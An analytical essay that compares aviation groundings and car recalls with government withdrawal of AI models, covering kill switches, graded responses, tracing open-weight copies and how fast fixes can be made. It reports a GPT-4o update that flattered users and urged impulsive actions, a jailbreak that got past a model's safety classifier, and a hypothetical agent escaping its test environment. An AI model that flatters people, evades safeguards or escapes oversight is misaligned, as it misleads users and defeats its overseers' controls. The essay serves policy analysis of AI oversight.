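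That requirement could let the least careful developer set the standard for everyone. If a regulator found the same fault in Boeing and Airbus aircraft, it would ground both. Maldonado would presumably answer that the US government has no such power over a Chinese model that people have already downloaded. Her requirement also gives little protection to a model well ahead of all the others, which is the case where a shutdown is easiest to justify.

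Boeing was still rewriting the 737 MAX's software when the Ethiopian crash happened, which shows the danger of leaving a product in use during repairs. Doing so is sensible when the harm in the meantime will be small or reversible. Maldonado accepts this limit. She would allow a global shutdown where there is a credible risk of catastrophe, and she wants Congress to write that authority into law.

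Other critics object to kill switches, mechanisms for shutting an AI system down in an emergency. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would require AI companies to keep the ability to shut down, throttle or suspend their models, according to the office of Rep. Ted Lieu, one of its sponsors. In a 2026 Washington Examiner op-ed, *An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it*, a group of lawyers and technologists call the idea science fiction. They want regulation to focus on rigorous testing, security by design and resilience, and they warn that a kill switch would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. For example, an attacker who gained control of the switch could cut off a model that hospitals rely on.

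This objection is weaker against groundings than against kill switches. The FAA grounds a fleet by giving an order that operators obey, so it does not need a device in each aircraft. The developer of a hosted model can already stop serving it, as Anthropic did in June.

### Keeping the procedure, grading the measures

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, Rasser (2026) accepts that the government needs emergency powers over AI models, but thinks officials in June had no option between inaction and a worldwide shutdown. He proposes an independent review agency and four levels of response. He does not compare AI oversight with aviation regulation, but each level has a rough equivalent there.

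| What the review finds | What Rasser would require | Nearest aviation measure |
|---|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring | Repair by a deadline while the aircraft keep flying |
| Moderate help to people who misuse the model | Conditional release, narrower access, more logging | New operating limits |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access, required fixes | Repair before further flight |
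| An acute national security threat | Emergency order, classified review, escalation across agencies | Emergency order grounding the fleet |

Aviation regulators already match the severity of their measures to the problem. Most airworthiness directives let the fleet keep flying, and a grounding is the most severe measure. People who reject the comparison because a grounding is all or nothing overlook these milder orders. The June export controls were blunter than what the FAA normally does.

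Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government. Any lasting restriction would need a written determination and a finding validated by independent experts. An order would lapse if officials missed the deadline of 72 hours for an emergency review or 30 days for the written determination. He also separates finding out whether a danger is real from having the legal authority to act on it, two tasks that the June episode ran together. Officials who lack that authority resort to tools like export controls, even if they have an evaluator, and orders issued without an evaluator go unchecked.

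A graded system still depends on somebody choosing the right level. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA had a full range of measures and chose one that was too mild. In June, the two sides disagreed about which level was right. Anthropic described a narrow jailbreak, which calls for a patch on Rasser's scale, while officials described a very capable model whose safeguards had failed, which calls for temporary restrictions.

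Choosing well takes expertise, and Rasser would build his agency around the Commerce Department's testing group, CAISI, which he says has roughly 30 staff. If each works 2,000 hours a year, a review as long as the FAA's 60,000-hour review of the 737 MAX would occupy all of them for a year. Rasser wants Congress to fund the agency properly, and his proposal would not work without that funding.

In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez, Ji and their coauthors (2026) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology support graded measures on technical grounds. They describe shutdown measures at several levels, from network connections down to chips. An operator could block one internet address or many, and disconnect a single chip or a whole data center. Broader measures do more collateral damage. Blocking one person's access may be enough to stop them misusing a commercial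 model, but stopping an AI agent that has escaped its test environment unnoticed may take several broad measures at once.

They argue that before giving an order, officials need to know the incident's source, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure, and how to check that it worked. This advice is for an incident already under way, whereas a grounding keeps aircraft on the ground after one accident to prevent the next. When Lutnick sent his letter, the known problem with Fable 5 was also a danger of future misuse, so there was no single user or server to disconnect.

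Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, write that three things about proposed kill switches remain "dangerously unclear": who would use them, what they would shut off, and when that would be justified. Rasser answers all three questions. His agency would decide, its order could cover only some of a model's functions or users, and its findings would have to justify the measure it chose.

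Rasser works at the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt founded to help the United States compete with China in technology. He was previously an executive at two AI start-ups. He argues that predictable rules would help American companies sell their models abroad. He says he is not arguing for Anthropic's preferred policy, and that the same process should apply to every developer whose models raise comparable concerns.

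### Other comparisons

People have also taken other lessons from aviation and proposed other industries as models. MIT News' *Stratospheric safety standards* describes how two MIT professors, Marzyeh Ghassemi and Julie Shah, looked to aviation for ways to keep biased AI systems from harming marginalized patients. Their argument concerned the industry's safety culture and regulation in general, not groundings.

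Drug approval is the main alternative to the aircraft comparison in Washington. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said in May 2026 that the White House was studying a security review before release, which he likened to how the Food and Drug Administration approves drugs. Amodei mentions drugs alongside airplanes. But a drug company tests a drug for particular uses and seeks approval for those, while the developer of a general-purpose model cannot list everything people will do with it.

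Maldonado chooses software vulnerability handling as the comparison, and it fits the technology most closely. But it relies largely on cooperation, so it helps little when a developer refuses to fix a fault or cannot. Feldgoise and colleagues point to industrial safety, where automatic systems halt a refinery or chemical plant when conditions become hazardous. These systems react to measurements such as pressure or temperature, and AI has few measurements that are equally clear.

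Amodei himself thinks the aviation comparison may stop holding. He says the most powerful systems may come to look more like "weaponizable nuclear materials", a threat to humanity as a whole, and that this could happen relatively soon. He gives the example of severe biological risks, because attackers would have a strong advantage over defenders. He does not want lawmakers to write rules for that stage yet. A power to ground models would probably be too weak by then, because governments restrict who may possess nuclear material before any accident happens.

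### Five open questions

How far the aviation comparison holds depends on five questions:

- Can a regulator find and stop every copy of a dangerous model?
- Can developers fix faults so quickly that nobody needs to withdraw the model?
- What does a withdrawal cost when people use one model for thousands of different tasks?
- How can anyone establish that a model is causing harm when there is no crash to investigate?
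- Who should be able to order a withdrawal, on what evidence, and with what right of appeal?

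## Finding and stopping every copy

The FAA can ground a fleet because it knows which aircraft are in the fleet and who operates them. Every airliner has a serial number and appears on some country's register. AI models have no such register. The developer of a hosted model knows which servers run it, but nobody can list every downloaded copy of an open-weight model.

### How a directive identifies aircraft

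Some airworthiness directives cover every aircraft of a model, while others cover only those with a particular configuration. After the Alaska Airlines blowout, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) applied to Boeing 737-9 (737 MAX 9) aircraft "with a mid cabin door plug installed", a panel that fills an unused exit. Those with a working door in that position could keep flying.

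A directive can also list aircraft by production number, as the FAA did when it ended the 737 MAX grounding in 2020, or it can target a single batch of parts. The FAA (2026) proposed a directive on three models of Rolls-Royce Trent engine after learning that a faulty repair had made one batch of compressor blades more likely to crack. Airlines would have to replace only the blades from that batch.

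Such precise orders work because records follow each aircraft. ch-aviation, an aviation news service, identified the Alaska Airlines aircraft by its registration, N704AL, and serial number, 67501. The registration changes if the aircraft moves to another country's register, but the serial number stays the same. Paperwork can also move with the aircraft. The FAA's *Approval of a Method of Compliance (MOC) to Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* kept the approved inspection method for a 737-9 valid for any later owner who operated the aircraft on the US register.

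### The 737 MAX 9 in January 2024

The FAA grounded the 737-9 on January 6, 2024, the day after the blowout. According to its *Updates on Boeing 737-9 MAX Aircraft* (2024), the order affected about 171 aircraft, and each inspection would take four to eight hours. The agency called the 171 a worldwide total, but also described them as the aircraft operated by US airlines or located in US territory. In its final rule, the FAA counted 144 on the US register, so the other 27 were probably foreign aircraft. The FAA put the labor cost of an inspection at no more than $680.

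Even at eight hours each, 171 inspections take less than 1,400 hours of work, and airlines could inspect many aircraft at once. The grounding lasted 20 days mainly because Boeing and the FAA first had to work out what mechanics should look for. The FAA approved a first method on January 8, but Boeing was revising its instructions by the next day. Mechanics then inspected 40 aircraft, and the FAA studied the results before approving a final process on January 24.

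That process was more thorough. According to the FAA (2024), mechanics had to inspect specific bolts, guide tracks and fittings, examine the two door plugs and dozens of related components, retighten fasteners, and correct any damage. Aircraft already inspected under an earlier version of the process needed additional checks. Operators also had to report their findings to Boeing.

The FAA insisted on inspecting every aircraft because the design was not at fault. It considered door plugs safe if they matched the original design, and it opened an investigation into whether Boeing had delivered aircraft that did not match. Finding every bolt in place on one aircraft did not show whether the next had all its bolts.

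Maintenance records could narrow the search. Alaska Airlines said in a statement reproduced by the flight-tracking service Flightradar24 that mechanics had recently inspected the door plugs on 18 of its 65 737-9s in depth, and it cleared those 18 to fly. The FAA was stricter, writing on January 9 that every 737-9 with a door plug would stay grounded until the agency found that it could safely return to service.

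Boeing had used an identical plug in an older model, the 737-900ER, and some airlines that checked theirs reported problems with the bolts. The FAA encouraged operators of that model to inspect the plugs but did not require them to, and it did not ground the aircraft.

### The MD-11 after the Louisville crash

In November 2025 a UPS MD-11 cargo jet crashed while taking off from Louisville, Kentucky. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reported that airport video showed the left engine coming off the wing along with its pylon, the structure that attaches the two. The three pilots and 12 people on the ground died.

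The FAA grounded all MD-11s on November 8, while the cause was still under investigation. Six days later it extended the order to the MD-10 and DC-10, which have similar engine pylons. The US register listed 167 aircraft of the three types. The FAA had allowed grounded 737-9s to fly to a repair base as long as the cabin was unpressurized, but an MD-11 needed separate approval for any such flight.

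The aircraft that crashed was 34 years old. FreightWaves' *NTSB links fatigue cracks to fatal crash of UPS cargo jet* reports that it had flown 92,992 hours and that investigators found fatigue cracks in two places in a lug, one of the metal fittings that held the pylon to the wing. UPS had last inspected that mount visually in October 2021 and had lubricated its bearings in October 2025, the month before the crash. A detailed inspection of the lugs was not due until 29,200 cycles (a cycle is roughly one flight), and the aircraft had completed 21,043.

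Years earlier, Boeing had told operators about failures of a bearing in the mount, but it had concluded that a failure would not endanger the flight, according to the NTSB. At hearings in May 2026, Boeing and FAA officials acknowledged that they had misunderstood the risk. Problems with the bearing are also hard to spot unless mechanics remove the engine (Funk, 2026, *UPS never required detailed inspection of part that failed*).

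After the crash, UPS found irregularities in the same bearing on three of its 26 other MD-11s (Lee, 2026, *Inspections found aft pylon mount bearing failures on 3 other UPS MD-11Fs*). All 26 had the same design, but most had not developed the fault.

The grounding lasted about six months. In May 2026 the FAA approved Boeing's procedure for returning MD-11s to service, which requires airlines to replace a component on every aircraft. Kulisch reports in *FAA clears grounded MD-11s for return to service* that FedEx planned to remove the pylons wherever its aircraft were parked and replace the bearings at its bases in Memphis and Indianapolis. UPS retired its MD-11s instead.

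FedEx had returned most of its 29 MD-11s to service by September 30 and plans to retire them by 2032, according to Reuters' *FedEx orders 16 Boeing cargo jets ahead of MD-11 retirement* (2026). One of them overran a runway in Miami in late November, and the NTSB is investigating.

### Wear and changing surroundings

Model weights do not wear out, so a copy that has answered a billion questions contains the same numbers as one loaded this morning. Aviation regulators can schedule inspections by age, flying hours or cycles, but similar counts for a model would not help predict when it might become dangerous.

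A model's surroundings can change while its weights stay the same. A jailbreak that nobody knew last week may be on a public forum today, or a business may connect the model to a new tool. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating jailbreaks accounts for such changes. One of its four criteria is how easily people can get hold of the technique, and that score rises as soon as someone posts the technique online. Another is how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond what other available tools can do, and that score falls if another developer releases an equally capable model without safeguards. It therefore makes more sense to reassess a model after events like these than at fixed intervals.

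A tester needs only one copy of a model, because the copies share their weights, whereas the FAA needed data from 40 aircraft before it settled on an inspection method for the 737-9. The tester still has to repeat each prompt, since a model can answer the same question differently each time. Some copies also differ slightly, because people often compress the weights to fit a model on a smaller machine, and this sometimes changes the answers.

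A bigger limitation is that the same weights can be safe in one configuration and unsafe in another. Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for example, share an underlying model but have different safeguards. The tools a model is used with also matter. In late September and early October 2026, an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese program for finding and testing security holes that ran on a DeepSeek model. In a customer-service chatbot, the same weights might do nothing more harmful than give a wrong answer about a refund.

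The closest AI equivalent to a door plug without its bolts is a server on which somebody forgot to switch on the safety classifier. Testing a different server would not reveal the problem.

Regulators could handle this as the FAA handled the 737-9, by specifying a configuration in the order. They might ban running a certain model with internet access unless a particular classifier is active, and allow other uses. To check compliance, they would have to inspect each deployment, much as mechanics inspected each aircraft. That is feasible for a hosted model, because a few companies control all the servers. For an open-weight model, inspectors would first have to find the deployments.

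### Where the copies are

The table lists where copies of a model can be, who could stop them, and how anyone else could tell that they had stopped. The last row covers rival models trained on the original's answers, which may have some of its abilities even though they are not copies of its weights.

| Location | Who can stop it | How fast | How others could tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own servers | Developer | Hours | Requests fail; server records |
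| Partner clouds | Cloud company or developer, depending on their contract | Hours to days | Requests fail on each cloud; server records |
| Licensed copy on a customer's machines | Customer | Days or longer | Customer's confirmation or an inspection |
| Fine-tuned version on the developer's servers | Developer | Hours, if its records link the version to the original | Requests fail; server records |
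| Fine-tuned version of an open-weight model | Whoever runs it | No limit | Usually no way to tell |
| Public download | Each person who has a copy | No limit | No way to tell |
| Stolen weights | The thief, or police who find every copy | No limit | No way to tell |
| Rival model trained on the original's answers | The rival developer, if it keeps the weights | Unaffected by an order against the original | Comparison of answers, which is rarely conclusive |

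Copies on the developer's own servers are the easiest to stop, because one order to one company can shut them down everywhere, including in countries whose governments would rather keep the model. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline for users in every country less than five hours after Lutnick's letter arrived. In March 2019, the last 737 MAX left service a week after the first national bans, because dozens of governments decided separately about aircraft that belonged to 59 operators.

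But outsiders can check a grounding more easily than a withdrawal. Kulisch used public flight-tracking data to follow FedEx's first two commercial MD-11 flights after the ban, one from Memphis to Los Angeles and the other to Miami. Anyone could have used the same data to catch an airline breaking the ban. A user who gets an error message from a withdrawn model learns only that this service no longer offers it. The developer might still be running the weights for its own staff or selling access under another name. To rule that out, a regulator would need the developer's server records and a way to confirm they were complete.

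Withdrawing a model can also involve partner cloud companies that host it, and Anthropic had to restore Fable 5 on partner clouds separately. An order addressed only to the developer could leave a model running on their servers, so it would be safer to name the cloud companies too.

Some organizations, such as banks and armed forces, want to run a model on their own machines, possibly without an internet connection. Such a licensed copy is the closest AI comes to an aircraft in an airline's fleet, because the developer knows who has it and the contract can require the customer to stop using it. The developer can also build in a license check that disables the model after a certain date, but it cannot remotely shut down a machine that is offline.

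Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on a company's own examples, to make it better at a particular job. Some developers offer this for hosted models and keep the resulting weights themselves. They can withdraw every fine-tuned version of a model if they have recorded which model each version came from. An order that names only the original model might miss these versions, just as the first MD-11 directive left out the DC-10. People who fine-tune open-weight models can keep their versions on any machine they choose, and the original developer may never hear of them.

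Theft of a model may also go unnoticed because copying a file leaves the original in place, whereas an airline would notice a missing aircraft. Anthropic's proposed rules would require thefts to be reported promptly, which would alert officials, but they would still have to find the copy. Even if police seized the thief's servers, they could not be sure that no other copies existed.

Withdrawing a model has no effect on other models trained to imitate it. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect answers from leading American models and reproduce their abilities. If Anthropic withdrew a model, anything a rival model had learned from its answers would remain in the rival's weights.

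### After the weights are public

Governments have little practice tracing open-weight models. On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. Their staff had spent seven months on it and requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which developed the coding tool Cursor. They concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the US economy and that much of this use was hard to track.

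The chairs say that a company can download a model once, adapt and rename it, and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. They consider these derivatives far harder to trace than a piece of equipment. Sales records do not help either. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb and DoorDash had no commercial agreements with Chinese model developers and had paid them nothing. Yet Airbnb's customized versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run.

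Download statistics can show that a model is popular, but not how many copies exist or where they are. One company may download a model once and load it onto a thousand servers, while another's software downloads the same file every night. Sites that host open-weight models also list derivatives, but only those that somebody has uploaded and labeled. Airbnb's customized models would not appear there unless Airbnb published them.

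Investigators with access to a machine can check whether it holds a known model by comparing the hashes of its files with the hash of the original weights. A hash is a short code that is practically unique to a file's exact contents. Any change to the weights produces a different hash, so this method doesn't detect fine-tuned or compressed versions, whereas an aircraft keeps its serial number when an airline replaces a seat.

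It is less clear how hard the models would be to remove once found. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairs warned removal would take several years and cost taxpayers billions. They base this on Huawei and ZTE, two Chinese makers of telecommunications equipment, whose products Congress paid $5 billion to replace in American networks. The comparison probably exaggerates the cost, because deleting a model doesn't require physical work on cell towers. Most of the work is choosing a replacement, adjusting the software around it and testing the result. DoorDash estimated that this would take six months for one model embedded in a larger system.

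The US government could still order companies like Airbnb and DoorDash to stop using a particular open-weight model, and they would presumably obey. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen on servers in the United States, where American courts can reach them. But the attacker in South Korea would ignore such an order, so a ban would mostly remove copies that answer customers' questions and leave the dangerous ones running. A grounding is harder to evade, because an airliner needs a runway, fuel and permission to take off, and a pilot who defies the order is easy to spot.

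Open-weight models are also becoming more capable. According to the House chairs, an American developer reported in September that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The American developer competes with Zhipu, but the US standards agency also rated Zhipu's model the most capable open-weight model for cyber operations so far. The chairs add that anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. People who wanted its cyber abilities would have no reason to switch to a corrected version.

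The comparison with a fleet fails in two opposite ways. A government can stop a hosted model faster and more completely than any regulator can ground an airliner, but no government or developer can recall an open-weight model after its release. Maldonado concludes that a legal power to switch models off would work fully only for hosted models with closed weights. She thinks any required evaluation of open-weight models should take place before they are published.

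Approving the release of a model's weights would be more final than issuing an aircraft's type certificate. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 and could still ground it in 2019, but a regulator could not undo a mistaken approval of a model's release. An American evaluation requirement also would not bind a company like Zhipu that publishes its models from China. Maldonado suggests that sanctions or other remedies under international law may be necessary for foreign models. Sanctions might discourage a company from releasing more models, but they would not remove copies of those already released.

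## Whether fast fixes remove the need for withdrawal

Developers can send out a repair to a hosted model very quickly, but finding the fault, building a fix and testing it can take weeks or months, even for software. This delay weakens the argument, made by skeptics of the aviation comparison, that nobody needs to withdraw a hosted model because its developer can repair it while people keep using it.

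### The stages of a repair

Repairing a product that people are already using has six stages:

- Detection: someone notices the fault.
- Diagnosis: engineers work out what causes it.
- Building: they make a fix.
- Validation: they test whether the fix works and whether it breaks anything else.
- Delivery: every copy gets the fix.
- Confirmation: someone checks that every copy has it.

Remote updating makes it faster to deliver a fix and confirm that it is installed, but not to notice the fault, understand it or test the fix. Mechanics have to go to each aircraft and record the work, whereas the developer of a hosted model changes files on servers and can see which version each server is running.

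A rollback can also shorten the earlier stages, because the older version already exists and has a track record. But it only works if a recent update introduced the fault.

### Two rollbacks

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 pitched nose-down while cruising from Cancun to Newark, and the autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, a notice from the French accident investigation agency, says this probably happened as the aircraft switched between its elevator aileron computers, which control pitch and roll. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people had minor injuries, according to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*. Solar radiation had probably corrupted data in one of the computers, according to Learmount's *Solar radiation and aircraft electronics* (2025).

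Airbus alerted airlines on November 28, 29 days after the incident. The FAA and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued emergency directives the same day. Airlines had to replace or modify the suspect computers before the aircraft's next flight.

For most aircraft, this meant restoring the previous software version. ch-aviation (2025) reported that mechanics could do that between flights in a few hours at most. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) estimated that the work would take three hours per aircraft. The directive covered 2,007 aircraft on the US register, of which about 550 might need the change. Airbus (2025) said that around 6,000 aircraft worldwide potentially had the problem, and that fewer than 100 still needed the fix by December 1.

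Some older aircraft needed new hardware. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) distinguishes computers that can load new software from those that cannot, and mechanics have to replace the second kind. Learmount wrote that nearly 1,000 of the oldest aircraft might need new units, though neither regulator's directive gives a count.

A quick fix kept the A320 grounding short but did not remove the need for it. Regulators did not ground the whole type, as ch-aviation noted, and A320s without the suspect computers kept flying. But an aircraft that had those computers could not carry passengers until mechanics had completed the fix, so regulators had in effect grounded that configuration.

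The fast fix also did nothing for passengers who flew with the suspect software in the 29 days before the order. Even after that delay, Airbus and the regulators acted without a full diagnosis. In July 2026 EASA still described the computer malfunction only as a "possible contributing factor".

OpenAI did something similar in April 2025 with GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) gives a day-by-day account. The company began releasing an update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. The new version flattered users, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions, a tendency researchers call sycophancy.

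By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's system instructions to reduce the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. That took about 24 hours, because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI had missed the fault before release. Its automated test results looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy and went ahead with the release.

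Four days after the rollback began, the company could give only an early assessment of the cause. It said that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial, may have together weakened the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of the changes rewarded the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up.

OpenAI did not need that explanation before it went back to the older version, because people had been using that version until a few days earlier and its behavior was known. The A320's previous software also had a record in service. In both cases an update seems to have introduced the fault, so going back removed it.

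### Two fixes that engineers had to build

Boeing could not fix the 737 MAX by going back to earlier software, because MCAS had relied on a single sensor since the aircraft entered service. The new software became mandatory more than a year and a half later than the FAA had first expected. Installing software on a parked aircraft is quick, so it caused almost none of that delay.

Validation took up much of the grounding, and the delay was justified because only the wider safety analysis revealed the flight control computer failure. If airlines had installed the software planned for spring 2019, they would probably have flown aircraft in which that failure was still possible.

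Fable 5 was three days old when Anthropic took it offline, so it had no earlier version either. The model came back 19 days later. Anthropic was also negotiating with the government during those weeks and gives no separate dates for building and testing the new classifier, so the engineering alone may have taken less time.

A later change to the same model is a better guide, because no government order was in force. Anthropic released Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, then worked to allow the harmless ones. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how staff rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. They then produced new training data, retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught dangerous requests. This took several weeks, so being able to deliver the result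 to every user almost at once saved little of the total time.

The table compares the four repairs. The times for building and validation overlap in the two cases where engineers had to make something new.

| Stage | A320 computers | 737 MAX software | GPT-4o update | Fable 5 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Same day | First crash, October 2018 | About three days | Within three days of release |
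| Diagnosis | Up to 29 days, and still incomplete | Nine days to the first directive; more faults emerged later | Mostly after the rollback | Amazon reported the technique |
| Building | None for most aircraft | About two years, with validation | None | At most three weeks, with validation |
| Validation | Mainly the old version's record | Failure tests, certification flights, outside review | Mainly the old version's record | Tests by Anthropic and CAISI |
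| Delivery | About three days for most aircraft | First US passenger flights about six weeks after approval | About 24 hours | One day on Anthropic's own services |
| Confirmation | Maintenance records | Sensor test and readiness flight for each aircraft | Server records | Server records |

Boeing could also prove more about its fix than Anthropic could about its own. Engineers can feed the 737 MAX's computers two conflicting sensor readings and check that MCAS switches off as designed. Anthropic can only measure how often its classifier blocks the technique Amazon found, which is more than 99% of the time.

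If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent, someone who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and Anthropic expects any answer that gets through to be of little use to an attacker. Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse afterward, so a persistent user might attract attention. But unlike sensor failures, which are accidental, misuse is deliberate, and people can vary their attempts until one works.

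### Recalls without a visit to the garage

Cars fall between aircraft and AI models. Many now receive software updates wirelessly, but the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), still treats such an update as a recall if it repairs a safety defect.

Under US law, a company that decides its vehicles have a safety defect must tell NHTSA and the owners, and must fix the defect free of charge. These duties apply whether the fix is a new brake hose or a software update.

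Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, shows what remains of a recall when nobody has to visit a garage. It owns all the affected cars, so it has no owners to notify. But it must still file a public report on how many cars have the defect, what went wrong, when the company found out and what the remedy does. NHTSA can then investigate whether the remedy worked.

One of these filings, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), can be used to date each stage of a repair. In April 2026 Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones six times. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made operational changes. On May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into freeway lanes where construction was under way.

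Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It decided on June 8 to recall 3,871 vehicles and began sending out new software on June 16, 29 days after the Bay Area incidents. Freeway trips resumed on June 25, and all the driverless cars had the update by June 29.

Waymo took 13 days to update its cars wirelessly, while airlines changed the computers on nearly all the A320s in about three. The airlines had a stronger reason to hurry, because their aircraft could not carry passengers until the work was done, whereas Waymo's cars kept earning money on city streets.

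After the June update, Waymo cars had eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). Waymo said nobody was hurt and no car crashed. California called Waymo's driverless cars "an imminent hazard to public safety" and banned them from the state's freeways.

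Waymo then stopped freeway trips nationwide. Days after the California ban, it issued two more recalls, according to *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026). Each appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. The recall for closed lanes still had no final remedy at the end of November. The June update may have fixed the causes Waymo had identified and left others. Either way, Waymo could not predict how its cars would behave at the next closed lane just from knowing that they all had the new software.

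An earlier recall had the same weakness. Waymo cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out. By the time Waymo filed the recall in December 2025, it had already delivered new software to every car and confirmed the delivery, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Eleven months later NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents took place after Waymo said it had finished updating the cars (Coglianese, 2026, *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

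At least one incident also involved a human error. In Austin on January 12, 2026, an unoccupied Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant whether the bus's signals were on. The assistant, in Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus while children were boarding. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes the video evidence. Testing the car's new software alone could easily miss a mistake like this. The same problem arises with an AI model's classifiers, instructions and tools, because repairing one may leave a fault in another.

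### Withdrawing a product while the fix is tested

While Waymo worked on the problem with school buses, the Austin school district had already asked it to stop operating at the times when children usually travel to and from school. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* excerpts a letter in which the district's lawyer wrote that five violations had occurred after Waymo gave assurances about its software updates. The letter said the district could not let Waymo "continue endangering our students while it attempts to implement a fix".

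Waymo replied that its recent fixes were sufficient and that it would not suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). NHTSA's inquiry is still open, but the incidents since then suggest the district was right to doubt the fix. The people at risk can't check a company's claim that a repair works until the product fails again or goes long enough without failing.

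The district's request was fairly modest, since the cars could have carried passengers for the rest of the day. Opponents of withdrawal similarly argue that a temporary limit, or a return to an earlier version, may give the same protection with much less disruption. Waymo's experience suggests that whether a limit protects people as well as withdrawal depends on the limit chosen.

The ban on freeway driving was effective while it lasted, because a car that stays off the freeway cannot enter a freeway construction zone, and Waymo's maps show where the freeways are. The company's limits on driving in floods were much less reliable.

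On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down, but drove in. The same day, Waymo restricted all 3,791 of its driverless cars from driving at times and places with a high risk of flooding, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo was still developing the final remedy. A month later, another empty car got stuck on a flooded street in Atlanta.

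The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis keep driving into floods* explains that the Atlanta storm caused flooding before the National Weather Service had issued any alert. Waymo's limit on where its cars could go failed because it required the company to predict flooding, which it did partly from those alerts. Waymo then resorted to withdrawal, suspending service in Atlanta, Austin, Dallas and Houston. San Antonio had already been without service since late April.

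Limits on AI models vary in the same way. Blocking almost all biology questions is like keeping cars off freeways, because the classifier does not have to distinguish dangerous questions from harmless ones. Anthropic calculated that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months, so it released the model with the broad block.

That choice gave many users worse answers. Anthropic refined the classifier in August and found in testing that it sent about 85% fewer biology requests to a less capable model. By Anthropic's later standard, the original block had redirected roughly six harmless requests for every one that still needed redirecting. Even so, the block affected people with biology questions, and everyone else could use the model. A broad block is also less secure than a map of freeways, since users can disguise a biology question as something else.

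Anthropic had built a margin into the cybersecurity safeguards too. It deliberately blocked many requests that were probably harmless, so that someone who got slightly past the classifier would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic believed the technique Amazon found reached only into this margin. If so, the safeguards were already working in June, and the withdrawal added little protection. Officials were worried about how much further someone could push the technique, and the margin could not settle that concern because its size was unknown.

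Anthropic could perhaps have spared most users the withdrawal by sending every cybersecurity request to Opus 4.8 while it built the new classifier. But it would have needed a classifier to recognize those requests, and Amazon had just found a way past the existing one. Opus 4.8 stayed online throughout, so for many customers the withdrawal was in practice a rollback to an older model.

The argument for withdrawing an aircraft or model during repairs is strongest when the possible harm is severe and neither an earlier version nor limits on use can be trusted to prevent it. The 737 MAX was such a case, since the revised crew procedure did not prevent the second crash. The argument was much weaker for the GPT-4o update. OpenAI could restore a usable older version within a day, so shutting down ChatGPT in the meantime would have made little sense.

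Limits can also become permanent if nobody insists on a proper repair. NHTSA guards against this by keeping the recall open. In its acknowledgment of the flood recall, NHTSA (2026) recorded that every car had the interim update but still listed the remedy as under development.

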